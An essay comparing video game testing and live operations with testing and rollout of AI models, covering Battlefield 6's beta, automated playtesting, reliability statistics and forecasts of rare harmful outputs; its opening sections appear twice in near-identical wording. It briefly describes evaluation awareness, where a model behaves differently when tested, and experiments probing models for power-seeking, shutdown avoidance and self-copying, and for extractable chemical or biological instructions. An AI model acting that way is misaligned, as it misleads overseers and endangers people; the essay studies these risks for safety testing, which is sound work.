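# What video game quality assurance and live operations can teach AI deployment testing

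## How games and AI models are tested, released and updated

Companies release online games and AI models to millions of people and keep changing them while people use them. Testers look for faults before release, and the public then finds faults that the testers missed. Game studios have been doing this for longer. Online role-playing games such as RuneScape and World of Warcraft received regular updates well over a decade before the first chatbot with a mass audience, so some of the studios' practices may be useful to AI developers.

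Quality assurance, or QA, is organised testing for faults before and after release. Live operations is the work of running, monitoring and changing a game or service while people use it. "Glitch" is players' term for game behaviour that the makers did not intend, and an exploit is a glitch that someone can repeat to gain something. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, often rely on glitches.

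### One game, from playtest to patch

Battlefield 6, a multiplayer shooter that Electronic Arts (EA) released on 10 October 2025, went through most of the usual stages in public. The earliest stage, testing code changes, happens inside the company. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Efficient Failure Analysis in Game Development* (Marini, Gisslén and Sestini, 2024) describes this stage for Frostbite, EA's in-house game engine, though not for Battlefield 6 specifically. Developers submit code changes faster than the test machines can check them individually, so the machines test them in batches, and when a test fails somebody has to work out which change broke it. A language model trained on about 2,500 past failures picked the change responsible out of four candidates 71% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

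EA next brought in outside players through a programme of playtests called Battlefield Labs, which ran more than 30 sessions, according to EA's pre-launch *Battlefield 6* update. The sessions produced telemetry, which is data that a product records automatically about how people use it and how it behaves. EA changed the maps based on records of where players moved, according to HotHardware's *Battlefield 6 Is Getting Major Last-Minute Gameplay Enhancements Based On Player Feedback*.

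A beta test is the use of an unfinished product by outside people before full release. Studios also use "beta" for a stage of the build. In the traditional order, described in *How Rare Automates Testing for AI (and More) in Sea of Thieves* (Thompson, 2019), an alpha build has working mechanics but incomplete art, a beta build has everything in place but many small bugs, and a "gold" build is ready to ship. EA held an open beta in August 2025, and its *Community Update* (2025) reported 420 million matches and 92 million hours of play, with 32% of players' deployments in the Assault role and 19% in Recon. That is as many hours as 46,000 full-time testers would work in a year, at 2,000 hours each, although players are there to enjoy themselves and few of them write bug reports.

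EA then weakened an overpowered shotgun and began investigating a "super bullets" bug, as PC Gamer's *Amid sweeping changes its refreshing to see that the Battlefield 6 beta* reported. The changes went through another round of testing in Battlefield Labs before launch, according to Windows Central's *Battlefield 6 announces big changes after open beta weekends end*.

At launch, the launch population replaces the testers. This term means the people who use the fully released product and the ways they use it. A studio running a live game monitors telemetry and player complaints, and puts most fixes and balance changes into regular patches. If a fault can't wait, the studio issues a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal update schedule. If the change makes things worse, the studio can roll back the software to an earlier version or the saved data to an earlier state. Rolling back the data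 also erases whatever players earned in between.

### One AI model, from evaluation to rollout

Chatbot updates follow a similar path. OpenAI described roughly the following process after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The developer trains a candidate version and runs evaluations, which are prepared tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of programming problems or a list of dangerous requests it should refuse. Testers also carry out red teaming, in which they deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. Experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether something feels off, which is about as close to a playtest as AI development gets. Some companies also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults.

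AI developers can also run a replay test, in which they give a new version of a model recorded past interactions and look at what it would have done. The developer of Retro City Rampage, a small independent game, did something similar by logging players' inputs and having the engine play them back, so that any difference in the output pointed to a bug. This works only if the same inputs always produce the same result. A chatbot's replies usually vary from one run to the next, and a real user would have responded differently to a different reply.

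The developer then tests the candidate model with real users. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get different versions and the developer compares the results. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the better version to a growing share of users, with checks between steps. The developer continues to monitor the model after that through telemetry, user ratings and automatic filters that flag worrying conversations, and can restore the previous model if problems appear. This rollback changes only the software and can't undo conversations that users have already had.

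The two processes follow a similar order of steps, but they test different kinds of things. An AI model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises that it is, or may be, under test, and it may then behave differently than it would with a customer. Game testers have never had this problem, because a build of a game such as Battlefield runs the same code whether an employee or a customer is playing.

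### How studios test

People do most game testing by playing the game. *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Petrillo and Guéhéneuc, 2021) reviewed 96 academic works along with conference talks, trade articles and developers' post-mortems of their projects. It concluded that developers rely almost exclusively on manual play and testers' own knowledge. According to the literature, automating tests is difficult because game logic and user interface are tangled together in the code, the design changes so often that tests go out of date, and randomness makes the same input produce different results. An engineer who can write automated tests also costs more than a tester who can play.

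Of 1,035 problems in the post-mortems, only 50 concerned testing, and the most common of these was too little testing. The small share might mean that testing problems rarely cause a project to fail, or that developers blame other things first.

A year later, the same researchers asked developers what they thought of automation. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo, 2022), 12 respondents judged seven research prototypes, most of them AI agents that learn to play. All 12 regularly tested by hand, and none used scripts to play their games. Their favorite prototype explores a 3D world and looks for places a player should not be able to reach. Eight wanted it, but only four thought it could fit into their way of working. Another prototype had been shown to find bugs its makers already knew about, and one respondent objected that those are not the bugs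 you want to find. Twelve respondents is a very small sample, and Politowski and colleagues say the study works best as a pilot.

*Computer Games Are Serious Business and so is their Quality* (Santos, Correia-Neto and colleagues, 2018) is based on 73 selected quotations from online forums for software professionals and a questionnaire with 38 usable replies. Nearly half of the 38 respondents thought the main difference between games and ordinary software was that games have unstable requirements and scope. Forum users said that most people who open an office program look for the path that works, while players often try to break the game. But only a small share of the participants were game testers.

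The studies agree, but they are less independent than they seem, because the 2021 survey takes several of its reasons against automation from Santos and colleagues. I conclude only that manual play was the normal way to test games in the late 2010s, and that people close to the industry had practical reasons for keeping it.

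## How games and AI models are tested, released and updated

Online games and AI models are both software that companies release to millions of people and keep changing while people use it. Testers look for faults before release, and the public then finds faults that the testers missed. Game studios were regularly updating online role-playing games such as RuneScape and World of Warcraft well over a decade before the first chatbot with a mass audience, so AI developers may be able to learn from the studios' practices.

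Quality assurance (QA) is organised testing for faults before and after release. Live operations is the work of running, monitoring and changing a game or service while people use it. A glitch is game behaviour that its makers did not intend, and an exploit is a repeatable way to gain something from a glitch. Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, often rely on glitches.

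### One game, from playtest to patch

Battlefield 6, a multiplayer shooter that Electronic Arts (EA) released on 10 October 2025, went through most of the usual stages in public view. The earliest stage happens inside the company. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Efficient Failure Analysis in Game Development* (Marini, Gisslén and Sestini, 2024) describes it for Frostbite, EA's in-house game engine, though not for Battlefield 6. Developers submit code changes faster than the test machines can check them one at a time, so the machines test them in batches, and when a test fails, someone has to work out which change caused it. A language model trained on past failures identified the correct change out of four candidates 71% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

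EA next had outsiders test the game through a programme of playtests called Battlefield Labs. The programme had run more than 30 sessions, according to EA's pre-launch *Battlefield 6* update. The sessions produced telemetry, which is data that a product automatically records about its use and behaviour. EA altered the maps based on records of how players moved, according to HotHardware's *Battlefield 6 Is Getting Major Last-Minute Gameplay Enhancements Based On Player Feedback*.

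In a beta test, people outside the company use an unfinished product before its full release. Studios also use "beta" for a stage of the build. Thompson's *How Rare Automates Testing for AI (and More) in Sea of Thieves* (2019) gives the traditional order. In alpha, the mechanics work but the art is incomplete; in beta, everything is in place but many small bugs remain; and a "gold" build is ready to ship. EA held an open beta in August 2025, and its *Community Update* (2025) reported 420 million matches and 92 million hours of play. That is as many hours as 46,000 full-time testers would work in a year, at 2,000 hours each, although players take part for fun and don't have to report bugs.

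EA then weakened an overpowered shotgun and began investigating a "super bullets" bug, as PC Gamer's *Amid sweeping changes its refreshing to see that the Battlefield 6 beta* reported. EA planned to test the changes again in Battlefield Labs before launch, according to Windows Central's *Battlefield 6 announces big changes after open beta weekends end*.

At launch, a product passes from its testers to its launch population, meaning the people who use it after its full release and the uses they put it to. A studio running a live game monitors telemetry and player complaints, and puts most fixes and balance changes into regular patches. For faults that can't wait, it releases a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal update schedule. If a change makes things worse, the studio can roll back the software to an earlier version or the saved data to an earlier state. Rolling back the data also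 erases whatever players have earned since then.

### One AI model, from evaluation to rollout

An update to a chatbot follows a similar path. OpenAI described roughly the following process after its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The developer trains a candidate version and runs evaluations, which are prepared tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as a set of programming problems or a list of dangerous requests it should refuse. Alongside the evaluations, testers carry out red teaming, a deliberate attempt to make the system fail or cause harm. Experienced staff also talk to the model for a while and judge whether something feels off, which is about as close to a playtest as AI development gets. Some companies add a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting faults.

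Developers can also run a replay test, in which they give the new version recorded past interactions and see what it would have done. The developer of Retro City Rampage, a small independent game, ran a similar test by logging players' inputs and having the engine play them back, so that any difference in the output pointed to a bug. This works only if the same inputs always produce the same result. But a chatbot's replies usually vary between runs, and a real user would have responded differently to a different reply.

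The developer then tries the candidate model with real users. In an A/B test, the developer gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares the results. In a staged rollout, the developer releases the chosen version to a growing share of users, with checks between steps. Monitoring continues after that through telemetry, user ratings and automatic filters that flag worrying conversations. If monitoring reveals problems, the developer can roll back to the previous model, but this can't undo conversations that have already happened.

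The two industries follow much the same order of steps, but they test different kinds of things. An AI model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises that it is, or may be, under test, and it may then behave differently than it would with a customer. Game QA has no real equivalent of this problem, because a build of Battlefield runs the same code whether an employee or a customer is playing.

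### How studios test

Game developers rely almost exclusively on manual play and on what their testers know, according to *A Survey of Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Petrillo and Guéhéneuc, 2021). The survey covers 96 academic works, along with conference talks, trade articles and post-mortems, which are developers' own accounts of how a project went. The literature gives several reasons for this reliance on manual testing. Game logic and user interface are tangled together in the code, the design changes so often that tests go out of date, and randomness makes the same input produce different results. An engineer who can write automated tests also costs more than a tester who can play.

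Only 50 of the 1,035 problems in the post-mortems concerned testing, and the most common complaint among those was too little testing. The small share might mean that testing problems rarely cause a project to fail, or that developers blame other things first.

A year later, the same researchers asked developers about automation. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (Politowski, Guéhéneuc and Petrillo, 2022), 12 respondents judged seven research prototypes that use automated agents to play the game. All 12 regularly tested by hand, and none used scripts to play their games. The prototype they liked best explores a 3D world and gets into places a player should not be able to reach. Eight respondents wanted it, but only four thought it could fit into their way of working. The makers of another prototype had shown that it worked on bugs they had defined beforehand, and one respondent objected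 that nobody needs help finding those. Twelve respondents is a very small sample, and Politowski and colleagues say the study can serve only as a pilot.

*Computer Games Are Serious Business and so is their Quality* (Santos, Correia-Neto and colleagues, 2018) drew on a somewhat wider base of 73 quotations from online forums for software professionals and 38 usable questionnaire replies. Nearly half of the 38 respondents thought games differed from ordinary software mainly in their unstable requirements and scope. One forum user said that people who open ordinary software mostly look for the path that works, while players often try to break something. However, only a small share of the participants were game testers.

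These studies agree, but they are less independent than they seem, because the 2021 survey takes several of its reasons against automation from Santos and colleagues. They support the fairly modest conclusion that testing games by hand was the norm in the late 2010s and that people close to the work had practical reasons for keeping it.

The British studio Rare, which runs the pirate game Sea of Thieves as a live service, automates much of its testing. Its earlier Kinect Sports games had needed a great deal of human testing, and a constantly changing game would have needed more, so Rare's engineers wrote automated tests into the code base as they built it. In an example Thompson gives, a skeleton that loses sight of a player is supposed to search the spot where it last saw them, and a test fails if it doesn't. Programmers have to pass the relevant tests before submitting a change. A server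 then runs all the smaller tests about every twenty minutes, and the multiplayer and performance tests overnight. When a test fails, screens around the studio turn red and nobody can add anything to the code until someone removes the change that caused the failure.

Rare had more than 23,000 tests and 100,000 checks on art and other assets by the time of a conference talk that Politowski and colleagues summarise. The studio credited them with a steady bug count and no overtime, but this is its own account of the project and includes no comparison with another game. Rare also kept its human testers, who focused on polish, while volunteer players called Insiders tried early builds and gave feedback.

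### Knowing that a result is wrong

Rare splits testing between machines and people because some correct behaviour can't be specified in advance, which a bigger budget would not change. The skeleton test works because somebody could write down beforehand what the skeleton should do. Politowski and colleagues define a test case as an input and a precise description of the correct output. The source of that description is called the test oracle, and the oracle problem is that many behaviours don't have one.

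A crash is always a bug, as *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out, but recognising most other faults requires some understanding of what the game is for. The paper's system, TITAN, uses a language model to play online role-playing games and relies on proxies for that understanding. If 20 actions pass without progress, TITAN asks the model whether the task is hard or broken. If an action that normally takes a second takes more than ten, TITAN flags it. About 30% of its alarms were false. Past behaviour is also an unreliable standard when that behaviour was wrong. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, includes one system that compares each frame of a video with an earlier frame, and another whose developers checked its findings against bugs that players had reported.

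TITAN completed 95% of 20 tasks across two commercial games, while three professional testers completed all of them. The testers went fairly directly to the goal and reached 27% of the possible game states in one game and 41% in the other, whereas TITAN reached over 70% in both. By exploring more widely, TITAN found a bug the testers had missed, in which a quest that required six kills was sometimes marked complete after five. It is unclear how many more bugs TITAN found overall, because the paper's tables give different bug counts for the testers.

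Agents have since become cheap and easy to set up. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), Riot Games researchers Maniar and Banatt connected ordinary commercial models to an unpublished role-playing game and told them to win it. One inexpensive model won in all three attempts, at a median cost of $0.69. A second program turns a successful run into a script that replays the quest on later builds without AI, which is close to writing Rare's kind of test automatically. This approach addresses much of the 2022 respondents' complaint about up-front cost, at least for a small game whose internal state the agent can read.

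Models have improved more slowly at noticing faults than at playing games. In Maniar and Banatt's bug hunt, the two best models each found 31 of 48 planted bugs, and one of them also found 11 that nobody had planted. Earlier in the year, the best model in *GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026) found 48% of 124 bugs in 30 small games. *GBQA* attributes the difficulty to the goal itself, since the agent must decide that "something is wrong" without being told what to look for. Its agent in effect creates its own oracle by predicting what should happen after each action. It then compares the prediction with what did happen and tries to reproduce any mismatch before reporting it.

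The gap is wider when the evidence is visual. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldAuditBench*, hid one anomaly in each of 213 tasks set in 3D worlds, such as a floating chair or a fence that a visitor can walk through. Human participants, about ten computer science doctoral students, found 83.4%. The best AI agent found 42.3%, and only 12.5% where an object changed over time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds*, then split the job into its parts:

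P(found) = P(in view) × P(triggered | in view) × P(recognised | triggered)

A small model trained for the purpose triggered 65.7% of the anomalies, compared with 85.0% for Gemini 4 Argon, a leading commercial model. The small model recognised only 19.0% of the anomalies it triggered, while Argon recognised 61.3%. For example, the small model walked through a fence without recognising this as an anomaly. When six small models explored and Argon reviewed their recordings, the success rate was 55.9%. Argon alone had about the same success rate but cost more than four times as much.

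Even when a person makes the final judgement, the AI's mistakes can affect it. Zhang (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, found that AI assistance made human testers better at identifying defects, but that they were misled when the AI was wrong.

Fun is especially hard to test. Politowski and colleagues call it the main specification of a game, and a forum poster in Santos and colleagues' collection says that no test for it exists. Some parts of it can be tested, though. Maniar and Banatt include balance among their categories of planted bugs. For example, a key item might appear 0.5% of the time instead of the intended 50%, and an agent can report that as tedious. People still have to judge whether the quest is worth playing, and Maniar and Banatt hope that automation will leave testers more time for such "tastemaking".

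"Helpful" is hard to specify in much the same way, though this is an argument by analogy that none of these game studies makes. Some AI failures are obvious, such as a server error or a reply that breaks off halfway. It is harder to tell whether a complete, fluent reply helped the person who asked. Developers rely on ratings by users, paid graders or other models, which measure approval. This is a bigger problem for AI than for games, because players know when they are bored, but someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction may be delighted with a wrong answer.

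### What a practice needs in order to transfer

Much of live operations consists of fixing faults that users found and testers could not. This works only if ordinary use exposes the fault and the operator can detect it. Having many users helps a great deal with exposure. Politowski and colleagues quote a post-mortem describing bugs so well hidden that more than 100,000 players needed four weeks to find them. Detection depends on the kind of fault, since software can report a crash automatically, but a wrong answer that pleased the user may leave no trace in the telemetry.

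The operator must also be able to repair the fault. Rare's programmers can change how a skeleton searches and run thousands of tests to see what else changed. An AI developer usually has to retrain the model or alter its instructions, and either may unintentionally change other behaviour. Lastly, the harm done before the repair has to be tolerable. An overpowered shotgun spoils some matches until the next patch, and if an exploit corrupts a game's economy, the studio may be able to restore the previous night's saved data. A rollback cannot help someone who has already taken the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice, so a fast repair after release is no substitute for finding faults of that kind beforehand.

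## Why testers miss rare faults that users find

Testers' chance of finding a fault before release depends mainly on how often the fault appears and how much testing they do. Suppose a fault appears with probability p in each trial, where a trial could be an hour of play or a conversation with a chatbot. It stays hidden in a single trial with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it stays hidden in all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so

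P(at least one appearance) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pn), where e is about 2.718 and pn is the average number of appearances in n trials.

Suppose a game has 200 testers who each work 2,000 hours a year, for a total of 400,000 hours. On launch day, a million people play for three hours each, for a total of 3 million hours. A fault that appears once per million hours appears on average 0.4 times during the year of testing and 3 times on launch day. The formula gives the testers a 33% chance of encountering it and the players a 95% chance. If the game has 100 such faults, the testers encounter about 33 of them, and the players encounter about 64 of the other 67 on the first day.

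These testers may have done nothing wrong. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault, they would need 3 million hours of testing, or 1,500 people working for a year. An open beta is a much cheaper way to get those hours. In the 92 million hours of the Battlefield 6 beta, a fault this rare would have appeared about 92 times.

Somebody also has to notice the fault and report it. If only one appearance in ten leads to a usable report, the testers' chance of catching the fault drops from 33% to 4%, and the launch-day players' chance drops from 95% to 26%. The formula assumes p is the same for testers and users, which is false for a bug that appears only when 50,000 people log in at once.

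For chatbots, the gap between testing and use is usually wider. Suppose a model fails badly in one of every 10 million conversations. A million test conversations have a 9.5% chance of including such a failure, while a billion real ones will include about 100. Most tests use far fewer than a million. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. With 1,000 queries, the chance of seeing the failure is one in 10,000.

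### What a clean test rules out

In practice nobody knows p, so the developer has to estimate an upper limit for it from the test result. If n trials produce no failures, the usual limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. This is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

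After 400,000 hours of testing without a crash, the studio's 95% upper bound on the crash rate is one per 133,000 hours, which still allows more than 20 crashes on launch day. After a million test conversations without a failure, the AI developer's bound is three failures per million, which allows 3,000 in a billion. In general, if a product gets k times as much use as testing, a test with no failures is compatible with up to 3 × k failures in use.

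The 95% means that a product with a failure rate above the bound would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. The chance that this particular product's failure rate is below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how likely a high failure rate was before the test.

### What repair adds

The argument so far assumes that faults stay in place, but a studio that runs a live game removes them as players find them. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows that if a program starts with N faults and people have used it for t hours, the remaining faults can't cause an average failure rate above N/(e·t).

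A fault that appears r times per hour and is removed after its first appearance has probability e^(−rt) of remaining after t hours of use. If it remains, it still causes r failures per hour, so it contributes an average of r·e^(−rt) failures per hour after time t. The table shows this average for three invented faults after 1,000 hours.

| Fault appears once per | Chance that it survives 1,000 hours | Average failures per million further hours |
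|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.45 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 9.9 |

The worst fault has a rate somewhere in between, because the frequent fault is almost certainly gone and the rare one, though almost certainly still there, causes little trouble. The derivative of r·e^(−rt) with respect to r is e^(−rt)(1 − rt), which equals zero when r = 1/t. At that rate, a fault's average contribution reaches its maximum of 1/(e·t), so N faults together contribute at most N/(e·t) on average.

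Suppose the invented game starts with 1,000 faults. After the testers' 400,000 hours, the bound is about one failure per 1,100 hours. After launch day, it is about one per 9,200 hours, because players have in effect tested the game for another 3 million hours.

For a live game with a steady audience, the bound on failures per day doesn't depend on the audience's size. A larger audience causes more failures per day but also uncovers faults sooner, and in the bound the two effects cancel exactly. After d days, the game has at most N/(e·d) failures per day. With 1,000 faults, that is at most about 37 a day after ten days and 4 a day after a hundred.

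All of this depends on some strong assumptions, which *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) lists. It assumes that the developer detects every failure and corrects its cause immediately, and that removing one fault leaves the rates of the others unchanged. It also assumes that the faults don't overlap, so their rates add up, and that people keep using the program in the same way, which means that testing has to resemble real use. Patch records and repair experiments test the assumption of perfect repair, and comparisons of beta testers with launch users test the assumption about use. There is already some reason to doubt perfect repair, since the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) warns that corrections sometimes introduce new defects.

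Imperfect detection is easier to handle. If a fault has to cause d failures before the developer fixes it, Bishop and Bloomfield replace t with t/d, and the bound becomes N·d/(e·t). A crash that sends an automatic report might have a d of 1 or 2. A chatbot's wrong answer that pleased the user could have a d in the thousands, and the bound would then be too high to be of much use.

The bound is also pessimistic because it treats every fault as if it had the worst possible rate, while real fault rates seem to vary enormously. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield get a less pessimistic result by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

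Adams analysed failures in large software systems in 1984. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults he studied each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time, or 44 million hours. The invented studio's testers would have a 0.9% chance of encountering any particular fault of this kind, and the launch-day players a 7% chance. Over the 92 million hours of the Battlefield 6 beta, the chance would be 88%. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from a fairly small number of frequent ones. This is good for most users, but it also means that a program can contain a great many faults that hardly anyone will ever see.

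Testing also brings diminishing returns. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The testers had removed the frequent faults early, so each later repair took longer to reach and improved the program less.

The bound applies less well to AI than the arithmetic of n trials. The arithmetic requires only a way to recognise a failure, but the bound requires a count of separate faults that a developer can remove one at a time. It is unclear what that count would be for a neural network, whose bad answers don't each come from a particular line of code. Retraining can also break the bound's assumption that each repair leaves the other faults unchanged.

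### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Most games don't need to be extremely reliable. One crash per thousand hours would annoy players but probably wouldn't ruin the game. Aircraft software has to be far more reliable, and engineers in that field worked out decades ago that testing can prove little about very rare failures.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the system would fail on average once every 10 billion hours. Testers would have to wait more than a million years for one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. One failure would still be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

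Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could do better by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement, using data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

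Faster testing helps, but not enough. If a system receives only one input a minute and engineers can test it a thousand times faster, finding the last bug still takes 19 to 66 years. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the trend holds far beyond the data.

A game with a million people playing at any given moment accumulates 10 billion hours of play in about 14 months. But these hours come after release, so they can't inform the decision to release it. A studio can usually accept finding a rare fault after release, but an aircraft manufacturer can't, and neither can an AI developer if the fault is that the model gives instructions for making a weapon.

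Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much a period without failures should change the expectations of someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, they put the chance of surviving another t hours at T/(T + t), so the chance of surviving another T hours is 50%. Engineers would therefore have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure to have even odds that it will run for a billion more.

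The answer changes a lot if engineers already know something about the program. Bishop and Bloomfield compared this formula with their own worst-case bound. Under that bound, a program with exactly one fault when testing starts has at least a 75% chance of surviving another T hours. That minimum falls to 24% if the program has five faults, and rises to 97.5% if there is only a 10% chance that it has any.

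The difference grows over longer periods. For a period 100 times as long as the test, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1% chance of running without failure, while starting with only a 10% chance that the program has any fault guarantees at least about 90%. A good argument that a program is probably faultless can therefore give more confidence than any feasible amount of testing. Engineers might be able to make such an argument for a short shutdown routine in a power station, but one is hard to imagine for an online game with thousands of interacting items or a chatbot that will discuss anything.

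Software engineers still face this limit. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop notes that the bounds engineers can get from prior testing aren't low enough for systems like avionics. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid after 20 years. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. How much engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect.

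Computers had meanwhile become fast enough to simulate very large amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini thought this shifted the doubt to other questions, such as whether the test oracle could be trusted to tell right results from wrong ones. AI evaluations have the same problem. Suppose a developer generates 10 million test conversations to look for a failure that occurs once in 10 million, and uses another model to grade them. The conversations will contain one real failure on average. If the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms. Someone then has to find the real failure among the false alarms, and the grader may not have flagged it.

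Littlewood and Strigini mention the option of setting a less demanding requirement at the start of a system's working life. They add that this is a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle. A staged rollout involves a similar trade-off, since the developer accepts some uncertainty about how the system will behave for early users in return for evidence about how it will behave for later ones.

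### Forecasting from near misses

Testers of AI models can often measure how close a model came to failing, which the aircraft engineers could not do. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, based a forecasting method on this randomness. They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a reply to it shows a particular behaviour. A query that has never produced a harmful reply can still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand, and testers learn more from that figure than from a simple pass.

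In the chatbot example, the failure rate of one in 10 million is the average elicitation probability across all conversations. The same average could mean that every conversation carries that risk, or that one message in 10 million causes the failure every time and the rest are harmless. In the second case, anybody who learns the message can repeat the failure at will, much as a player repeats an exploit.

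Jones and colleagues therefore concentrate on the riskiest queries. In a sample of 100 queries, the highest elicitation probability will be roughly the level that one query in 100 exceeds. A million queries will probably include one at the one-in-a-million level. The researchers try to estimate that level from a small sample, somewhat as hydrologists estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood from a few decades of river records.

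The method first converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the top scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S ≈ a·ψ + b

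Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They then set S to 1/n and extend the line to find the score that only one query in n exceeds.

The risk can grow quickly as the number of queries increases. Suppose, for example, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^(−6), or one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^(−3.6), or about one in 4,000. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 3.6, a factor of 0.6. If the trend is a straight line on the transformed scale, the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then reach 10^(−2.16), or 0.7%, and one in 100,000 should reach about 5%. A test with 1,000 queries would very probably have produced no harmful reply.

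The method can forecast three quantities:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries
- the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad reply when the model answers each of n queries once

Aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is 1 − (1 − p)^n with a separate p for each query. Jones and colleagues found that this risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

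They tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, up to 900 times the sample size. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The misuse forecasts came that close 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

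The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

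Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each query and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right about whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

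The other kind of behaviour was misaligned action, or action against the developer's intentions. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model for a particular job, such as acting as a medical assistant. The model then answered multiple-choice questions that gave it the chance to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently in open-ended work than in a multiple-choice test.

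A developer could also use the method after release, by tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and estimating how much longer the service can run before a failure becomes likely. Game telemetry, by contrast, mostly records things that have already happened. A studio could keep similar records of near misses, such as how close a server came to running out of memory, but many game bugs, such as a quest that completes after five kills instead of six, give no warning.

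These experiments differ from a real release in two big ways. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones covers six orders of magnitude, and Jones and colleagues tested about three. They also drew the test and "deployment" queries from the same source, whereas real users may find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to its defences.

### Later tests of the forecasts

The forecasts are only as accurate as the elicitation probabilities behind them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that a single reply can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 attempts per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and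 Qwen to 64%. The most resistant model, Olmo-3-7B, rose from 0.3% to 18%.

Making ten thousand attempts per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number needed. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and then weighted each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the developer has but most outside testers don't.

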